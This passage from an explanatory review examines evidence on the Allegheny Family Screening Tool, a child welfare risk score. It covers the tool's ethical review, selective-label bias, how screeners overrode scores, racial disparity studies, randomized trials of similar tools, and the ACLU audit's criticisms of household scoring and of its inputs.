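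On race, they contrasted the AFST with predictive policing. A policing tool trained on biased stops may recommend more stops, exposing people to punishment. A high AFST score leads to an inquiry that can correct a mistaken score, and to services meant to help. They approved the tool on conditions including staff training, limits on who sees the scores, effective services, continued monitoring and adequate funding. They added that deciding not to use the most accurate predictor available would itself be ethically questionable. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services quoted that line with approval in its reply, *Ethical Analysis* (2019).

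Because of the review, the county withholds scores from investigators so that a high score does not bias their findings. The review also led the county to let the developers use race as a predictor if doing so substantively improved accuracy. Including race did not, so the developers left it out.

The comparative argument is sound, but the rest of the case is weaker. It assumes that investigations help, though the developers acknowledged that an investigation can harm a family. The appeal to accuracy also fails the oracle test, because even the most accurate predictor of placement may be predicting the wrong thing. The reviewers were not complete outsiders either. The county's own account lists both in the consortium that won the contract to develop the tool, and NCCPR, an advocacy group that opposes needless removals of children, has called the word "independent" a stretch.

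### Families the county never investigated

The developers trained and tested the model on only 46,503 of the 76,964 records, those from reports that staff had screened in. But screeners use it on reports before anyone has decided whether to investigate them. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are observed only for cases that an earlier decision selected.

Training a model only on investigated families can distort the scores. Suppose screeners investigate families with little recorded history only when the caller sounds alarmed. The families they investigate will then be in more danger than similar families they don't, and a model trained on them will overstate the risk for a similar family whose caller was calm. The racial comparison at score 20 has the same weakness. If staff investigated Black families on thinner evidence, the comparison is between groups that were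 selected differently.

Researchers who study bail have handled selective labels by treating cases as if courts assigned them to judges at random, then comparing strict judges with lenient ones. That method does not work for Allegheny because its screeners sit together and discuss their cases. The audit team did have partial evidence from families who were screened out, then reported again and investigated. The models seemed to predict well for these families, but families with a second report are not typical of those screened out.

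Chouldechova then worked on methods for estimating what would happen without an investigation. Placement cannot be the outcome in these estimates, so Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, predicted whether the hotline would receive another report within six months. They estimated from over 30,000 Allegheny calls that a conventional model understates the risk for families whom investigation had helped. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) added a way to adjust an existing score so that its error rates, measured against what would happen without intervention, are nearly equal across groups. Both methods assume that the records capture everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

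### What screeners did with the score

A fair score does not guarantee fair decisions if the people who see it don't follow it. Chouldechova and colleagues wrote that "fairness is a process property, not just a model property", and supported this with data on 11,157 reports that the hotline had screened since the tool's launch. Supervisors overrode nearly 1 in 4 mandatory screen-ins, some more often than others. Staff screened in more than 25% of reports at every score, including the lowest.

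Decisions followed the workers' own ratings of risk and safety, which they entered before seeing the score, much more closely than they followed the score. The ratings and scores had no clear relationship with each other. This was partly to be expected, since workers were rating an allegation that the model ignores. The researchers also suggest that the county had not fitted the tool well into its handling of calls from a new statewide hotline, and that the model's performance may have deteriorated, in which case some overrides were justified. They did not yet know whether the overrides made screening better or worse.

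### When the tool displayed the wrong score

A software fault later gave Chouldechova a way to study the overrides. For some reports, the live database wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, and the AFST displayed a score based on those zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the score should have been and compared it with what workers saw and did. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate and those about families with an open investigation.

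| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for a mandatory flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for a mandatory flag, after the tool | 71% |
| Tool displayed a mandatory flag | 66% |
| Tool displayed a mandatory flag by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | about 30% |

The rise from 58% to 71% shows that workers took the tool into account, but they did not follow it blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they were about twice as likely to screen in a report whose score was too low as one whose score was correct or too high. Investigators accepted more than half of the underscored families for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been warranted. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the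 top band, they treated those reports much like correctly scored ones.

The most likely explanation is that workers had heard the call and could look up the history the tool had missed in the same county records. They had also learned the job before the AFST existed. New workers who have always had a score might rely on it more, and workers without access to the underlying records would have been less likely to notice anything wrong.

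However, the fault did not affect reports at random. In a later and more detailed analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared reports that should have had the same score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. The odds of a screen-in were 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. If workers had only recognized the error and corrected for it, the odds would have been equal. The families whose scores were too low probably had more problems that the model did not measure, and workers may have been responding to those problems without suspecting that the score was wrong.

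The later analysis contained only 41 mistaken flags. Its estimates suggest that a flag may have led workers to investigate some families unnecessarily, but the sample is too small to be sure. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. The study therefore gives good evidence that experienced workers can avoid missing a child when a score is too low, but much less evidence that they can disregard a mistaken flag.

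Fogliato and colleagues also estimated that if the county had investigated the same number of reports strictly by displayed score, it would have screened in 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the others. The actual figures were 62% and 53%, so human discretion cut the gap from 15 points to 9. Workers overrode the tool at similar rates for both groups, and the gap narrowed because they also considered factors that the score left out. Whether the smaller gap was fairer depends on how many children in each group were in danger, and the screening records don't include that.

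## The Allegheny tool's effects and the objections to it

The racial gap in investigations was smaller with staff using their discretion than it would have been if the AFST alone had made the decisions. This does not show whether the tool widened or narrowed the gap, because staff were already investigating Black children more often than white children before the tool was introduced.

### Two comparisons

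In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analyzed discretionary reports from January 2015 to May 2018, including the last 19 months before the county began using the tool. They also worked out what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and no one else.

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
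|---|---|---|---|
| Staff without the tool, 2015–16 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical), 2016–18 | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

The study's title refers to the difference between the tool's 20-point gap and the staff's 9-point gap. The tool's gap is partly a result of the cutoff of 15, which produces a larger gap than almost any other cutoff from 10 to 20. But the staff's gap was smaller than the tool's at every cutoff the researchers tried.

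To find out why, the researchers observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. Most said the tool scored families with long records in public systems too high. One caseworker wanted to screen out a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have been pointless. Some workers also adjusted for callers who are too quick to report Black families. These conversations took place three years after the decisions in the data, so they can only suggest explanations.

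Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using nearly 80,000 discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child. With the tool, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Cheng's figures also show a fall, from 11 points to 9. The tool alone would have widened the gap, but staff who could overrule it ended up with a slightly narrower one than before.

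Rittenhouse and colleagues call Cheng's exercise "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. That is a fair point about the tool's actual effect, but the exercise still matters to any agency that might automate screening to save money, as some of the AFST's critics fear.

A narrower gap can mean fewer investigations of Black families or more investigations of white ones. In Cheng's figures, both groups' rates rose after 2016, but the white rate rose more. In Rittenhouse's unadjusted figures, which go back to 2010, the white rate barely changed and the Black rate fell by about four points. It is hard to say which account is right because the studies use different starting years, and one counts children while the other counts reports.

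Rittenhouse and colleagues found most of the narrowing among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where investigation is the default. The gap there fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds, and stayed down. Across all reports, it fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again. The gap in removals within three months, originally 3.7 points, fell by 1.9 points.

This design cannot separate the tool's effect from anything else that changed the racial gap from 2016 onward. For removals, the researchers checked their result against abuse reports, where the score plays no part in screening. The estimate barely changed, to 1.7 points, but was less certain and significant only at the 10% level. They could not run the same check for screening, because staff screen in every abuse report.

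Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also found that staff missed fewer serious cases. Reports that staff screened out but that were followed by a child entering foster care within six months fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of all reports for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. This measure treats a removal as proof that staff should have investigated, an assumption that the tool's critics dispute. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract to the county and disclose interests in a data analytics company. All three researchers acknowledge that an unwarranted gap of 6 to 7 points remained.

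### The Stanford evaluation

The county also hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. In their first evaluation, in 2019, they found that the tool had narrowed the racial gap in screening but may have widened the gap in accuracy.

In November 2018 Allegheny County replaced the tool's original model with a LASSO regression, which drops weak predictors by setting their weights to zero. The county kept the threshold for high-risk reports at 18 and added a recommendation to screen out some low-scoring reports.

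Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) summarizes the second phase. The evaluators compared about 31,000 children in neglect reports from before the tool, mostly from January 2015 to July 2016, with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. They adjusted for age, race, sex, risk score and other factors, and made the same comparison for abuse reports. About a year of the later period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. The abuse comparison only partly accounts for the pandemic's effects, which may have differed between neglect and abuse reports.

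Low-scoring children became less likely to face an investigation and high-scoring children more likely, as the county had intended. The racial results were less certain:

| Outcome | Share of the Black–white gap eliminated | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 32% | No |
| Case opened for services | 92% | Yes |
| Removal within six months | 100% | No |

The estimate for removals in the bottom row is so imprecise that it could be due to chance, so it does not show that the county eliminated the gap. The result for case openings is firmer, and the corresponding gap for abuse reports shrank by only 15%. But the county thinks other changes in policy and practice probably explain why it opened fewer cases overall, so the tool may not have caused even this result.

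### Randomized trials of similar tools

A trial in Colorado provides better evidence of cause and effect, though for a different tool. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in one of the state's largest counties, where teams of about five workers decide which reports to investigate. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for randomly chosen households but not for the others. Vaithianathan and colleagues built this tool too, but it had no threshold above which an investigation became the default. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months.

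Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records, which do not depend on what the child welfare agency decides. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). The index result is the clearest, but it deserves some caution because they registered the six components in advance and not the index that combines them.

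The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what the caller had just reported. If so, a score can improve decisions even when workers don't follow it.

The trial is much weaker evidence on race, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. When teams had the score, the rates were similar. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Differences in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed, but not significantly. An earlier draft had reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a problem with a statistical software command.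 The county's 2023 summary, which relies on an earlier draft, still marks the narrowing as significant.

A second trial tested scores at a later stage, when supervisors handle investigations. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer later reports of maltreatment. They found no evidence that access widened racial disparities. Allegheny keeps its scores from investigators, so these results do not directly apply there.

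### How much attention workers pay

Scores often change fewer decisions than supporters or critics might expect. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a tool related to Allegheny's. The teams discussed 207 reports, some of which had scores. Workers took notice of very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they usually explained it away, for example by saying the tool gave too much weight to old history. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and they saw no resistance to the tool on principle.

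Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used a technical limitation in a large, unnamed county in the western United States, where the software could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. In about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, teams with access to the score were somewhat less likely to screen in low-risk reports, and they gave some of those they did screen in a less intrusive kind of assessment. Access had no such effect on higher-risk reports, and the effects faded with time. In Allegheny, the lasting change was among high-risk reports, which suggests that the county's default to investigate them matters more than the score itself.

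Chouldechova and Lingwei Cheng found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) that less experienced hotline workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool arrived. Senior workers were also far more likely to screen reports in, even at the same score. As senior workers leave, a county may lose some of the independent judgement that has limited the effect of the tool's errors.

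### Poverty and public records

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the AFST confuses poverty with poor parenting. Its data come from public agencies, which poor families deal with more often. For example, the county has records of a parent's visits to a public clinic but not to a private therapist. Several of the workers Cheng and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint.

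The county replied that for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families without benefits would have had. Its 2018 redesign also dropped the public benefits data because their format had changed. But the county's comparison holds the rest of a family's record constant, and Eubanks argues that poverty adds to the rest of the record too. One supervisor similarly told Cheng and colleagues that jail or mental health records could still raise the scores of families on welfare.

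A stronger defence is that poverty itself may put children at risk. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that the link between poverty and maltreatment is causal. If so, a tool that picks up poverty could be predicting real danger, though it would still not show whether a family needs an investigator or help with the rent.

### The ACLU audit

The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), written with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examines choices that the developers treated as technical. The auditors mainly studied the version of the tool in use in 2021. They asked the county for comment twice before publishing but received none.

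Their example of household scoring is a family with three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18. The caller is worried about the five-year-old. The county could show the screener all three scores, or only the five-year-old's. Its actual rule applies to any household with a score of 18 or more and a child under 16. This family qualifies, so the screener sees a "high risk" label with no number, and an investigation becomes the default.

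The rule labels 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk when applied to the county's records from 2010 to 2014. When the auditors scored children individually, the two groups' scores were much more alike, except at the very top and bottom of the scale. Family size does not explain the difference, because Black households also had higher scores than other households with the same number of children.

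Before it had the tool, the county required staff to assess every child in a household. That makes sense, since the 15-year-old may be in danger even if the caller noticed only the youngest. The requirement justifies calculating three scores, but not withholding from the screener which child the warning is about. The developers also reported the tool's accuracy child by child. When the auditors measured it by household, which is how the county uses the tool, accuracy was sometimes lower and the racial differences larger.

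The audit's other main criticism is of the data the tool uses. Juvenile probation records appeared for 27% of Black households and 9% of others. The auditors also found people whose inputs differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had a history with public behavioural health services. Scores were up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had that history.

Some of the tool's inputs are permanent, whatever a family does now. For example, the tool counts whether a parent has ever been in the county jail, regardless of the charge, how long ago it was, or whether the parent was convicted. This input applied to 65% of Black households and 40% of others.

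The argument for using all these inputs is that they make the model more accurate. The county wanted to decide with as much information as possible, and its ethical reviewers had warned against passing up the most accurate predictor. But when the auditors retrained the model without the probation records, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. When they also removed the behavioural health records and the permanent inputs, the total drop was still less than 0.01. The county would therefore need some other reason to keep these inputs. Since accuracy hardly changes without them, the remaining inputs probably carry much of the same information, so removing them might help families less than the auditors hope.

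### Families' views and the disability complaints

Chouldechova and her coauthors wrote in 2018 that the AFST had strong community acceptance. Her next study of the subject, *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019), was less reassuring. The researchers held workshops with 83 people, including families who had dealt with child welfare agencies, agency employees and service providers. Distrust of the existing system contributed greatly to participants' discomfort with algorithms. The researchers proposed more transparency and better communication. Workshops cannot measure how common such views are in Allegheny County, but they suggest that better explanations would address only part of the problem, since much of the distrust predated any algorithm.

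The behavioural health data also raise a legal question, because American disability law covers many of the conditions they record. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the AFST discriminated against families with disabilities, after several people filed complaints the previous autumn. The department has not made any outcome public.

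### Present use in Allegheny and elsewhere

Allegheny County's website still described the tool as in use in October 2026. Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using a similar child welfare algorithm in 2022 after people raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and California's Department of Social Services abandoned plans for one partly for the same reason. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who mention both cases, think that such concerns should not automatically rule a tool out. They also warn other agencies not to assume that they will get the same results as Allegheny, because much of the improvement there seems to come from the default to investigate high-scoring reports.
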